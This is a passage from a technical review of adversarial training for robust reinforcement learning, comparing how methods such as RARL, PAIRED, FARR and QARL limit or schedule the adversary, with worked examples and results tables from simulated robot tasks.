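A more direct approach gives the adversary the reward C − η²D and adjusts η during training. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) used the same kind of penalty. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) raises η when the estimate of C − η²D is positive and lowers it when the estimate is negative. The rule settles where η² = C/D, the weight that CoDRA recalculates at every update.

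This makes the adversary's strength depend on where the designer puts zero on the cost scale. Lee and Lee trained a simulated four-rotor drone using a cost function that gave it a bonus for every step. Its total cost was therefore usually negative, which lowers η and strengthens the adversary until the damage cancels the bonus. A larger bonus would make the adversary stronger, whereas under a fixed weight, adding a constant to the total cost has no effect.

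In random winds of up to 5 m/s, the drone's average cost on the first of three flight paths was −9.20, compared with −7.63 for the best baseline, DDPG. In winds of up to 20 m/s, the costs were −5.04 and 0.18. But the baselines had trained only in winds of up to 5 m/s, because they failed to learn in stronger ones, so part of the large gap at 20 m/s is due to the difference in training. In the lighter winds, DDPG stayed closer to the target, with an average error of 0.13 m against 0.17 m. Lee and Lee attribute its higher cost to tilting and oscillation.

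The same experiment shows why the ratio is hard to interpret. The drone trained against an adversary followed its path more closely in winds of up to 5 m/s than in winds of up to 15 m/s, but its average ratio of cost to squared disturbance was higher in the lighter wind (247, compared with 59).

### Limiting the damage per push

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, borrow an idea from physics: a dissipative system cannot store more energy than it receives. They give each state a stored quantity F(s), and require that on average

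F(s′) − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖),

where w is the disturbance, r is the reward signal and λ sets how much the disturbance may affect that signal. Both players pay a penalty for violating this limit. CoDRA rewards an adversary for doing a lot of damage with a small push, while this constraint penalises it for doing so. A larger push actually loosens the limit, so the method still needs a hard cap on the force.

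The theory doesn't fully match the algorithm. The inequality comes from control problems where r is an error that should stay small, but a running robot's reward is large when it does well. The proof also requires F to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but in practice a network learns F from estimates of how much better each action is than average, which can be negative.

Zhai and colleagues trained each method with seven seeds and tested it on 100 combinations of body masses. The table gives the average number of combinations in which the robot failed less than 2% of the time.

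| Task | No adversary | RARL | Domain randomisation | Dissipation constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | 59.2 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Two poles | 36.3 | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

The result on Hopper is more impressive because domain randomisation was trained on the test masses. Zhai and colleagues also varied the cap on the adversary's force from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pole tasks, RARL's performance fell rapidly above a certain cap, while the constrained method could use stronger adversaries. The cap had little effect on HalfCheetah, and results on Hopper fluctuated.

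They then flew a real drone with a controller trained in simulation. The controller's errors were smaller than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but larger in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). The drone also flew through two gates while carrying an extra 98.7 g. They didn't report real flights with RARL or ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the constraint contributed.

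### Calculating the adversary's effect

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) points out that training with a learned adversary is slow because the adversary needs new experience whenever the protagonist changes. The soft-minimum formula, −τ log E[exp(−V/τ)], avoids this by giving the adversary's effect directly.

A simulator gives only one next state at each step. If the algorithm puts that single sample into the formula, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave V, which removes the adversary's effect. The algorithm therefore has to average exp(−V/τ) over many next states before taking the logarithm. Zhang, Hu and Li do this with robust fitted-Z iteration, which trains a function Z(s, a) to predict the average. They say that the method works only for KL penalties and may suit small action spaces best.

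Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, cover a wider family called φ-divergences (or f-divergences), which includes KL, total variation and chi-square. For all of these, the penalised minimum equals

max over η of { η − τ E_P₀[φ*((η − V(s′))/τ)] },

where the choice of divergence determines the function φ*, and η is now one number for each state and action. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

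1. Train a function g(s, a) to predict the best η from stored transitions.
2. Train Q(s, a) to match the reward plus γ times the expression above, using g(s, a) for η.

Both steps use only data from the nominal model. For total variation, if the adversary can always reach a failure state worth 0, the expression simplifies to the average of min(V, τ), so the penalty caps the value of every next state at τ. In the previous section's gamble, which returned 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, a τ of 5 gives a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

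### Data requirements

The data have to cover much more than the states and actions a good policy normally reaches. Panaganti and colleagues' guarantee requires coverage of every state and action that any policy might reach in any model the adversary might choose. Lowering τ enlarges the set of models the adversary can choose from.

For KL, the bound on the policy's shortfall also contains the factor (τ + H)exp(H/τ), where H = 1/(1 − γ) and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The shortfall falls with the square root of the amount of data. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the change in coverage, these are the relative amounts of data needed for the same guarantee:

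| τ | Relative amount of data |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 20 | about 1,100 |
| 10 | about 20 million |

These amounts are upper bounds, and a real task may need far less. They rise so steeply because KL estimates depend heavily on rare failures, as in the previous section's example. For chi-square, the corresponding factor grows only in proportion to 1/τ when τ is small. For total variation, it shrinks as τ does, because the cap leaves a smaller range of values to estimate.

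Panaganti and colleagues reduce the coverage requirement with a second algorithm, HyTQ, which combines stored data with new experience from the nominal model. The stored data then mainly have to cover what the best robust policy does. Their guarantee for HyTQ covers only total variation, because for other divergences the same approach gives a bound that grows exponentially with episode length.

Tang and colleagues deal with scarce data by lowering the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly. They also warn that finding the best η can be numerically difficult for some divergences. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), the agent starts without a dataset and learns in the nominal environment. The paper measures success by the gap between the best robust value and the value of the current policy, summed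 over all training episodes.

### Experiments without a learned adversary

Most of this work consists of proofs, so the practical evidence comes largely from related methods. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) replaces the adversary with an extra term in the value function that accounts for uncertain simulator parameters. The method improved performance in altered benchmark tasks and in transfer tests with the four-legged Unitree A1 robot, but it uses an uncertainty set rather than a divergence penalty.

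In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) used a short list of simulators with different physics. For each update, they calculated the value of the next state under every simulator. Their robust version used the lowest value, and their soft-robust version used the average. Both did better than ordinary training on nine simulated tasks with altered physics. Taking the minimum over a list removes the risk that a learned adversary will miss the worst model, but the list contains only the models the designer thought of. The soft-robust result supports averaging over models but is little evidence for or against KL penalties.

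### When a penalty on the policy hides an adversary

Many standard algorithms penalise the protagonist's own policy π for moving away from a reference policy π₀, or reward it for being random. Rewarding randomness, measured by entropy, is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. Brekelmans and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that such a penalty already protects against certain changes to the rewards. For a single decision,

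E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + τ log E_π₀[exp(Δ/τ)] }.

The hidden adversary subtracts Δ(a) from the reward for action a and is penalised by the last term for doing so. Its best choice is Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the reward for actions that the protagonist chooses more often than the reference policy does. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 10 and 6, the reference policy chooses them equally often, and τ is 5.

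| Action | Reward | Probability under the best policy | Δ | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 8.39 |
| B | 6 | 0.31 | −2.39 | 8.39 |

A policy that always chose A would lose 3.47 and earn only 6.53. The protection comes from spreading probability over several actions, so it disappears if engineers deploy only the most likely action, as they often do.

This adversary gains nothing by lowering the rewards for all actions equally, because the penalty then equals the harm it does. The penalty therefore helps with a disturbance that worsens the robot's preferred option but leaves others open, such as an obstacle on one of several routes. It does not protect against a headwind that slows every gait by the same amount.

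Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended the idea to changed dynamics. However, their guarantee requires replacing the original reward with its logarithm plus a bonus for unpredictable next states. Adding an entropy bonus to the usual reward doesn't give the same guarantee. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* combines a KL penalty on the policy with a separate worst case over the dynamics, so it doesn't rely on the penalty for robustness to changed dynamics.

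The penalty that Andam and colleagues tested, for changing actions when the readings change slightly, guards against sensor errors instead. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends it to several cooperating agents. The method uses a greedy adversary to find the errors, and the policy's update takes into account how the adversary will respond, to make training more stable. Policies for traffic lights and simple simulated particles became more robust to noisy observations and changed dynamics.

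Their theorem covers only observation errors. Like the limit that Andam and colleagues cite, it is loose for long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is informative only if observation errors shift the action probabilities by less than 1% in total.

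## Can the adversary be kept to tasks that remain solvable?

Hard limits and penalties control how much the adversary disturbs the robot, but neither depends on whether the disturbed task can still be solved. Another approach is to change the adversary's goal, so that it looks for tasks where another policy would do much better than the protagonist, or for the hardest task that still allows an acceptable return. The adversary can also weaken its disturbance wherever the protagonist would otherwise have no good options. All three methods need an estimate of V*, the best return any policy could achieve in the disturbed task, and they can fail when that estimate is poor.

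### Rewarding the adversary for regret

*Regret* is V* − R, where V* is the best policy's return and R is the protagonist's. If a maze has no route to the goal, the best policy fails too, so the regret is zero. An adversary rewarded with the regret therefore gains nothing by building such a maze.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this idea into a training method called PAIRED. Since V* is unknown, PAIRED trains a second policy, the *antagonist*, which attempts the same tasks as the protagonist but is on the adversary's side. Each round has four steps:

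1. The adversary designs an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The estimate can be positive even if the two policies are identical, because it compares one side's best attempt with the other's average.

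The following example from the paper shows how the choice of objective can change the best policy. Success is possible only in environment 1.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

An ordinary robust objective selects A, which never succeeds, because A avoids losing 1 point in an environment where no policy can succeed. Minimising the largest regret selects B. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the largest regret produces a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that returns vary less among successes and among failures than the gap between the two groups.

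"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" (2020) tested PAIRED on mazes the agent could only partly see. The table gives success rates on two difficult mazes designed by a person, from five training runs with ten attempts per run.

| Test | Trained on random mazes | Ordinary adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

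In a second experiment, the adversary added torques to Hopper's joints, and its strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training iterations. At full strength, an ordinary adversary drove the return to zero for the rest of training. With the same torques available, the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and the resulting policies performed better under changed mass and friction. This shows that regret can compensate for a budget that is far too large. Dennis and colleagues didn't test whether PAIRED beats an ordinary adversary with a well-chosen budget. Their adversary also observed only the time step, so it couldn't time its torques to the robot's posture.

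### Regret in a hopeless task

Regret can be positive even when a task is unsolvable. In a maze with no route, regret is zero because a failed attempt earns nothing and no better result is possible. But on the bridge from the earlier example, a robot that tries to cross and falls loses 1, when it could have lost nothing by staying on the bank.

Suppose the adversary can choose any takeover probability from 0 to 0.2. If the robot always stays on the bank, regret is highest at 0, where crossing would have earned 1. The adversary therefore applies no disturbance, which gives the robot a chance to learn to cross. If the robot always crosses, regret is highest at 0.2, where the robot earns −0.79 and could have earned 0 by staying. The adversary therefore chooses 0.2, which makes the task one that no policy can do acceptably.

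The robot minimises its largest regret by choosing at random before each episode whether to cross, with about a 56% chance of crossing. Its largest regret is then 0.44. A robot that maximises its worst-case return never crosses.

### Adjusting how hostile the adversary is

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, generalised regret by letting the adversary maximise

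−αR + (1 − α)V*.

This α weights the two parts of the adversary's objective and is unrelated to the takeover probability in the PR-MDP. At α = 1, the adversary minimises the protagonist's return, as an ordinary adversary does. At α = 0.5, it maximises half the regret, which is equivalent to maximising regret. At α = 0, it ignores the protagonist and looks for the environment with the highest possible return.

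Suppose the adversary can choose between an unsolvable task, where R = V* = 0, and a solvable one, where R = 4 and V* = 10. It scores 0 on the first and 10 − 14α on the second, so it prefers the solvable task when α is below about 0.71.

This threshold falls as the protagonist improves. At α = 0.7, the adversary switches to the unsolvable task once R passes about 4.3, less than half of what the protagonist could achieve. At α = 0.6, it switches at about 6.7, and at α = 0.5 it does not switch before R reaches 10. Much lower values of α cause a different problem, because the adversary then favours easy tasks. At α = 0.2, a task the protagonist has already mastered, with R = V* = 10, scores 6, while a task with R = 0 and V* = 7 scores only 5.6.

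To estimate V*, Huang and colleagues train an "oracle" policy in whatever environment the adversary currently produces. They also make each of the protagonist's updates account for how the adversary will respond, as in a *Stackelberg game*, where one player moves first and the other reacts. This requires second derivatives, and the computation needed for them grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

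In one of their 2022 experiments, the protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. An ordinary adversary soon learned to block the lane, and the protagonist learned only to drive to the end of the ramp and crash. With α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight into the far lane. It also did much better than the alternatives when the researchers varied the other car's aggressiveness. But the methods differed in their learning algorithm as well as the adversary's goal, and the ordinary adversary received three updates for each of the protagonist's.

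A test on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, isolates the effect of α better. The adversary could delay the protagonist's commands by up to ten steps. Policies trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 coped best with fixed delays, while those trained at 0 were fragile and those trained at 0.6 or 1 were over-conservative. This matches the calculation above, in which any α over 0.5 eventually leads the adversary back to unsolvable tasks. Huang and colleagues also adjusted α automatically during training, choosing the value that best improved both parts of the adversary's goal at once. This worked about as well as the best fixed values.

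### Setting a minimum achievable return

Another option is to keep the ordinary worst-case objective but rule out tasks that are too hard. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a task *λ-feasible* if some policy can achieve an expected return of at least λ in it. In their method, FARR, the adversary minimises the protagonist's return but receives a large penalty C if it chooses a task that is not λ-feasible.

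If C exceeds any return the protagonist could earn, every infeasible task is worse for the adversary than every feasible one, whatever the protagonist does. Any equilibrium of this game is therefore also an equilibrium of the game with the infeasible tasks removed. The designer doesn't have to know in advance which tasks are infeasible.

In the bridge example, setting λ to 0.2 would limit the adversary's takeover probability to about 0.05. Setting λ to 0 would allow any probability, because a robot that stays on the bank always earns 0. So λ has to be higher than the return for doing nothing.

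Lanier and colleagues illustrate FARR with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary hides it in the left cabinet, the middle cabinet (which is harder to reach) or the right cabinet (which is locked). The robot doesn't know where the bowl is and has to decide whether to look for it, with a penalty for failing. An ordinary adversary hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. Under FARR with λ = 1 and C = 500, the adversary chooses the middle cabinet, and the robot learns always to try.

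Their second example, Lava World, is a 5 × 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary chooses a hidden goal square, which may be in the lava. The robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava costs 15 points and ends the episode, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, the feasible goals are exactly those on the platform.

An ordinary adversary always put the goal in the lava, so the robot learned to jump into the lava at once, losing 15 points, instead of searching the platform for 20 steps. Training on random goals produced the same behaviour, because most squares are lava. The regret adversary mostly chose platform goals but still used some lava ones, since a robot that searches for an unreachable goal loses more points than it has to. FARR had the best worst-case return over platform goals.

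The Lava World results also depended heavily on the training algorithm. Lanier and colleagues used Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which builds a collection of policies for each player, much as GRAD does. When they instead trained a single policy for each player continuously, the policies cycled, and neither FARR nor PAIRED achieved a worst-case return above −9 on the platform goals.

### Why low regret can leave a poor worst case

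Even if every task is feasible, minimising regret can give a different policy from maximising the worst-case return. As an invented example, suppose two tasks have best possible returns of 10 and 4, and there are two policies to choose from.

| Policy | Return in task 1 | Return in task 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Minimising the largest regret selects X, because Y has a regret of 5 points in task 1. But if the robot needs at least 3 points to avoid damage, only Y is acceptable. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because successful returns span 6 points, from 4 to 10, which is more than the 3-point gap between success and failure. A regret adversary looks for the task where the protagonist could improve the most, which may not be the task where it does worst.

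Lanier and colleagues tested this difference in 2022 on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The adversary chose a probability distribution for horizontal forces on the robot's torso, and some distributions made the task practically impossible. For each robot, they tried three values of λ and measured the worst return over the feasible distributions.

FARR did well at every value of λ, while the ordinary adversary always chose impossible conditions and the protagonist failed to learn. Regret and random training both did well on Hopper at λ = 600, the highest threshold, and regret training also did well on HalfCheetah at its highest threshold, 1,000. At most other thresholds, they failed against some feasible distribution of forces.

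FARR had an advantage in this test because it trained with the same λ that defined the test, while the other methods didn't use λ. A designer who chose the wrong λ might see less benefit. Lanier and colleagues recommend FARR mainly when the requirements of the task determine λ, for example when every task the robot will really face allows some minimum return. They suggest that even if λ is unknown, tuning one number may be easier than setting separate limits for dozens of physical properties.

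The method also takes a lot of compute. Each round added three new tasks and required training four policies, one as the new protagonist and one per new task to estimate V*. So about three-quarters of the policies served only to check feasibility. The adversary found new tasks by random search, which is adequate for the two numbers that define a force distribution but would work poorly for a disturbance with many parameters.

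### Weaker disturbances in dangerous places

FARR accepts or rejects a whole task. Schott and colleagues instead adjust the disturbance at each state, so the adversary can push hard on the bank and gently on the bridge. For each state s and action a, they compare the best achievable value with no adversary, Q_nominal, and the best achievable value under the strongest adversary, Q_worst. An attack is *reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

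Q_worst + f(Q_nominal − Q_worst)

for every state and action. The designer chooses f, the fraction of the gap that must remain achievable. Schott and colleagues also write this fraction as α, but it works in the opposite direction to Huang and colleagues' weight. A higher f makes the adversary weaker, while a higher weight on −R makes it more hostile.

Suppose a risky action has a nominal value of 10 and a worst-case value of 0, and a safer one has values of 8 and 6. The formula gives 10f for the risky action and 6 + 2f for the safer one.

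| f | Risky action | Safer action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Safer |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | Safer |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.8 | Risky |

The safer action is preferred when f is below 0.75. This threshold is approximate because the formula gives a minimum, and the strongest attack that satisfies it everywhere may leave some actions with values above that minimum. In a small grid world, exact robust planning produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal. With f = 0.3, the policy reached the goal while still allowing for disturbances.

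The designer still has to choose a sensible maximum disturbance. If the strongest adversary can reduce every action to the same minimum value, the safer action loses its advantage. For example, if both worst-case values are 0, the risky action is worth 10f and the safe action 8f, so the risky action is better at any f above 0. Schott and colleagues prove that in this case, the best policy for the undisturbed task is also optimal under the reward-preserving adversary. Raising the maximum disturbance for this adversary can therefore make the protagonist less willing to take a safe route, whereas raising a hard limit usually makes it more cautious.

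These values can't be calculated exactly for a robot with continuous states, so the algorithm trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the return a reference policy would get after a disturbance of a given size. The reference policy is a copy of the protagonist that lags slightly behind it. At each state, the algorithm tries 40 sizes, each 25% smaller than the one before, and finds the largest that preserves the required return. A standard gradient attack sets the disturbance's direction.

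The adversary draws the size of its disturbance at random from a distribution in which 99% of draws fall below the limit and the average is about a fifth of it. The protagonist therefore practises mostly against small disturbances, unlike one whose adversary always uses the largest size allowed.

The 2026 experiments cover only attacks on sensor readings in HalfCheetah. Schott and colleagues continued training an already trained policy for 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Values of f from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The policy trained at 0.6 got more reward than those trained with random attack sizes, both with no attack and against the main attack at every size tested. Against two other attacks, some policies trained at a single fixed size or with random sizes did slightly better at particular sizes.

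The comparison may favour the new method because it had three settings to tune and the alternatives had one. The tests also used the same kinds of gradient attack as training, without a newly trained adversary. No experiment disturbed the robot's physics, so there is still no evidence that the method helps a simulated robot withstand pushes.

### When a hard task looks impossible

If the estimate of V* is too low, these methods may discard the tasks the protagonist most needs to practise. For the solvable task with R = 4 and V* = 10, if the antagonist also reaches only 4, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible task. FARR with λ = 5 would penalise the adversary for choosing it. For reward-preserving attacks, the error can go in either direction, because the reference policy determines the nominal and worst-case values as well as the value under attack.

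Dennis and colleagues suspected that an antagonist that stopped improving would limit how difficult the environments could become, so they tried drawing the antagonist from a group of policies. These versions did worse than the original, perhaps because the adversary could no longer coordinate with a single antagonist. Without that coordination, their theory guarantees only that at equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, and a poor protagonist can meet that standard if the antagonist is also poor.

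Training the antagonist for longer may not help. If it has the same algorithm and starting point as the learner that got stuck in front of the bridge, it gets stuck there too, so the unlearnable task looks unsolvable.

The same error can affect the test. Lanier and colleagues identified the feasible tasks for their MuJoCo tests by training seven policies on each of 121 force distributions, using the same algorithm and settings as for the protagonist. If that algorithm could not learn a solvable task, the test would exclude that task too, so failing to learn it would not lower FARR's score.

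Later work often drops the antagonist and estimates regret from the protagonist's own experience. One common estimate is the highest return the protagonist has achieved in an environment minus its predicted average return. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this estimate and another on 2,500 simulated robot navigation tasks and found that both were poor at identifying tasks the protagonist could solve only some of the time. The first tended to favour tasks that the protagonist already solved. True regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, so the problem was the estimates rather than the objective.

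One proposal is to score each task by p(1 − p), where p is the protagonist's success rate. The score is highest at p = 0.5, but it is zero for any task the protagonist never solves, even if another policy could solve it.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that the problem persists. In their test mazes, the agent sometimes has to find a key and unlock a door. Choosing mazes by either of the older regret estimates gave extremely poor results, and p(1 − p) did poorly too. Their own estimate, which gives more weight to episodes that turn out worse than the protagonist's value network predicted, worked much better. But an impossible maze can get a high score if the network's predictions are too high, so they set the score to zero for any maze that the protagonist has never solved.

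This rule can discard hard but solvable tasks. On the bridge with a takeover probability of 0.05, the untrained robot crosses about once in 1,700 episodes. If the designer allowed 100 attempts, the robot would have a 94% chance of failing them all, in which case the rule would classify the task as impossible.

Even exact regret can misdirect training if the protagonist lacks information that the best policy for each task has. In the earlier wind example, a robot that can't tell the wind's direction has to brace, so its regret of 3 (10 for leaning the right way minus 7 for bracing) can never fall. If it also has a regret of 2 on icy ground, which practice could remove, the adversary will always choose wind over ice. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can stall in this way and proposed a method that continues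 to improve the policy on other tasks. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) makes the same criticism, that once regret can't fall any further, it no longer indicates what the policy could still learn.

### Do excluded tasks hide real dangers?

An agent's behaviour can matter even in a task that is unsolvable by the designer's standard. Suppose a car can't avoid a collision, but braking reduces the penalty from 100 to 20 (invented numbers). With λ = 0, FARR excludes this situation, so the car never practises braking in it. Regret keeps it, because a car that fails to brake does 80 points worse than it could have. For emergencies like this, regret is the better objective, as long as the antagonist has learned to brake.

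It also matters when a method checks whether a task is solvable. FARR checks from the start of an episode. If a safe road around the canyon earns 0.3, a takeover probability of 0.2 is feasible at λ = 0.2, and the robot can learn to avoid the bridge. A reward-preserving adversary also checks from the middle of the bridge, and weakens its disturbance there. Real wind does not weaken when a robot is in danger, so if f is too high, the robot may learn to cross a bridge it should have avoided.

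In the bowl example, Lanier and colleagues similarly assume that in deployment the bowl is always in a cabinet the robot can open, so it makes sense to ignore the locked one. But suppose that finding the bowl gives a reward of 2 and trying and failing gives −10 (again, invented numbers). If the bowl is in a locked cabinet more than one time in six, a robot that always tries will do worse on average than one that never does.

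Rutherford and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 random solvable tasks, then retested it on those where it had done worst, to reduce the effect of bad luck. Designers could also test the finished policy on the tasks they excluded from training, to see whether it fails safely. Trying some of those tasks with a different training method or a human operator could reveal that they were solvable after all.

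## Does raising the adversary's power gradually help?

At a takeover probability of 0.05, the robot at the bridge should cross, but it learned to stand still because it faced the adversary before it had learned to walk across. A *curriculum* may prevent this by starting with an easy version of the task and making it harder as the learner improves. In adversarial training, this means starting with a weak adversary and gradually strengthening it.

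### How the order of training changes the result

Suppose the robot first practises without an adversary. Once x, its probability of going on at each step, has passed 0.77, the designer can introduce the adversary, and training will keep increasing x until the robot learns to cross. The final task and the learning algorithm are the same as when the adversary is there from the start, but an untrained robot learns mostly from its falls, while a robot that always goes on falls in only 40% of its attempts.

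Zhai and colleagues give another reason to limit the adversary's power. In systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, so the adversary can improve faster than the protagonist.

A gradual increase can also leave the robot too bold, whereas meeting the adversary too early makes it too timid. Suppose the designer then raises the takeover probability to 0.1, where always going on earns −0.30 and standing still earns 0. Reducing x slightly, from 1 to 0.95, lowers the return to −0.31, so an algorithm that makes small improvements keeps the robot crossing. The robot starts to back away from the bridge only at a takeover probability of about 0.11, although standing still is better from 0.067 onwards.

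### Weaker pushes or badly aimed ones

A designer can raise the adversary's budget during training (a force schedule) or keep the budget fixed and make the adversary more competent (a competence schedule). Under a force schedule, the early pushes are small but well aimed. Under a competence schedule, they can be as large as the budget allows, but their direction and timing are nearly random, so they mostly cancel out over an episode.

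Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL) uses a competence schedule. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. It changes the usual game to

max over μ of min over ν of { E[R] + βH(μ) − τH(ν) },

where μ is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, and H is a policy's entropy. The number τ is the adversary's *temperature*. A high temperature rewards the adversary for being unpredictable, and at zero it cares only about doing harm.

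If Q(s, b) is the protagonist's return after push b in state s, the adversary's best policy is to choose b with probability proportional to exp(−Q(s, b)/τ). For example, if one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 4 and another leaves it with 10 (invented numbers), the adversary is exp(6/τ) times as likely to choose the first. An equilibrium where both players choose this way is a *quantal response equilibrium*. Economists use it to model *bounded rationality*, where people usually pick good options but sometimes make mistakes.

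| Temperature, τ | Probability of the more harmful push | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | nearly 1 | 4.0 |

Up to a constant, the entropy term is also a KL penalty, with uniformly random pushes as the reference. At a very high temperature, the adversary therefore still pushes at random, whereas a high penalty for departing from the nominal model would make it leave that model unchanged.

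### The QARL training loop

QARL keeps a probability distribution over temperatures instead of a single value. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw several temperatures from the distribution.
2. At each temperature, run both policies and update the adversary. Then do the same for the protagonist. Both policies receive the temperature as an extra input.
3. Run test episodes and use them to estimate the average return under possible new distributions.
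4. Move the distribution as close as possible to a target concentrated near zero, subject to two limits. The estimated average return must not fall below a threshold ξ, and the new distribution must stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from the old one.

In the experiments, the average temperature starts at 0.05 and the target's average is 0.001. Under the KL limit, the first update can lower the average only to about 0.043, and reaching the target takes at least a dozen or so updates. At a temperature of 0.05, the adversary is already about seven times as likely to choose one push over another if it lowers the protagonist's return by 0.1 more. Whether the initial adversary is completely random, as Reddi and colleagues describe it, therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

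Reddi and colleagues also varied the KL limit. When it was too tight, the temperature fell so slowly that the adversary was still partly random at the end of training. When it was too loose, the adversary changed too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt, which also stopped the curriculum from progressing.

The full method, QARL, scored higher than two simpler schedules on two tasks, using robots with changed mass and friction. On Hopper-Hop, QARL scored 28, a linear decrease in temperature scored 19, and an automatic schedule for a single temperature scored 22. On Cheetah-Run, the scores were 260, 233 and 218, in the same order. But QARL scored 43 on Hopper-Hop in the paper's main comparison, and this 15-point difference between experiments is larger than its lead over either simpler schedule on that task.

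### The comparison on 15 tasks

The main comparison used 15 simulated tasks with ten seeds per method. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, trained with no adversary. In the table, "performance" is the return against a fresh adversary, and "robustness" is the average return on robots with changed physical properties and no adversary. The table gives both as percentage changes relative to SAC, averaged over the tasks.

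| Method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | Temperature, adjusted automatically | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | No schedule | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin training | No schedule, but noisy policy updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) | Maximum force, raised linearly | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | Maximum force, adjusted automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |

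QARL was more robust than both SAC and RARL on all 15 tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck. The average gain is less reliable, because small differences between low scores can produce large percentages. On Hopper-Stand, QARL scored 12 and SAC scored 4, a gain of 200%. The median gain was about 26%.

The Hopper-Stand results also look odd because SAC scored 248 against a fresh adversary but only 8 with no adversary. A competent adversary can't raise its victim's score this much, so either the adversary failed to learn or the two tests differed in some other way.

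The best evidence that the order of adversary strengths matters comes from a task where the robot must swing up a pole and is rewarded only when the pole is nearly upright. An adversary can easily keep an untrained robot from ever finding that reward. Against new adversaries, QARL scored 203, SAC 188 and RARL 47.

In a maze, a four-legged robot had to walk through an area where the adversary blew wind across its path. Training with RARL produced a poor policy. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could still reach the goal in winds up to four times as strong as in training.

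### Did the force schedules get a fair test?

The Force Curriculum uses the same kind of update rule as QARL, but its distribution is over the adversary's maximum force. Comparing it with RARL therefore comes close to testing a gradual increase in force against constant full force. The gradual increase did worse on both measures. Reddi and colleagues regard the method as a heuristic without QARL's theoretical basis, but that doesn't explain the low scores, and some individual results suggest a more specific problem.

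| Task | Force Curriculum, fresh adversary | Force Curriculum, no adversary | QARL, no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 476 | 63 | 483 |
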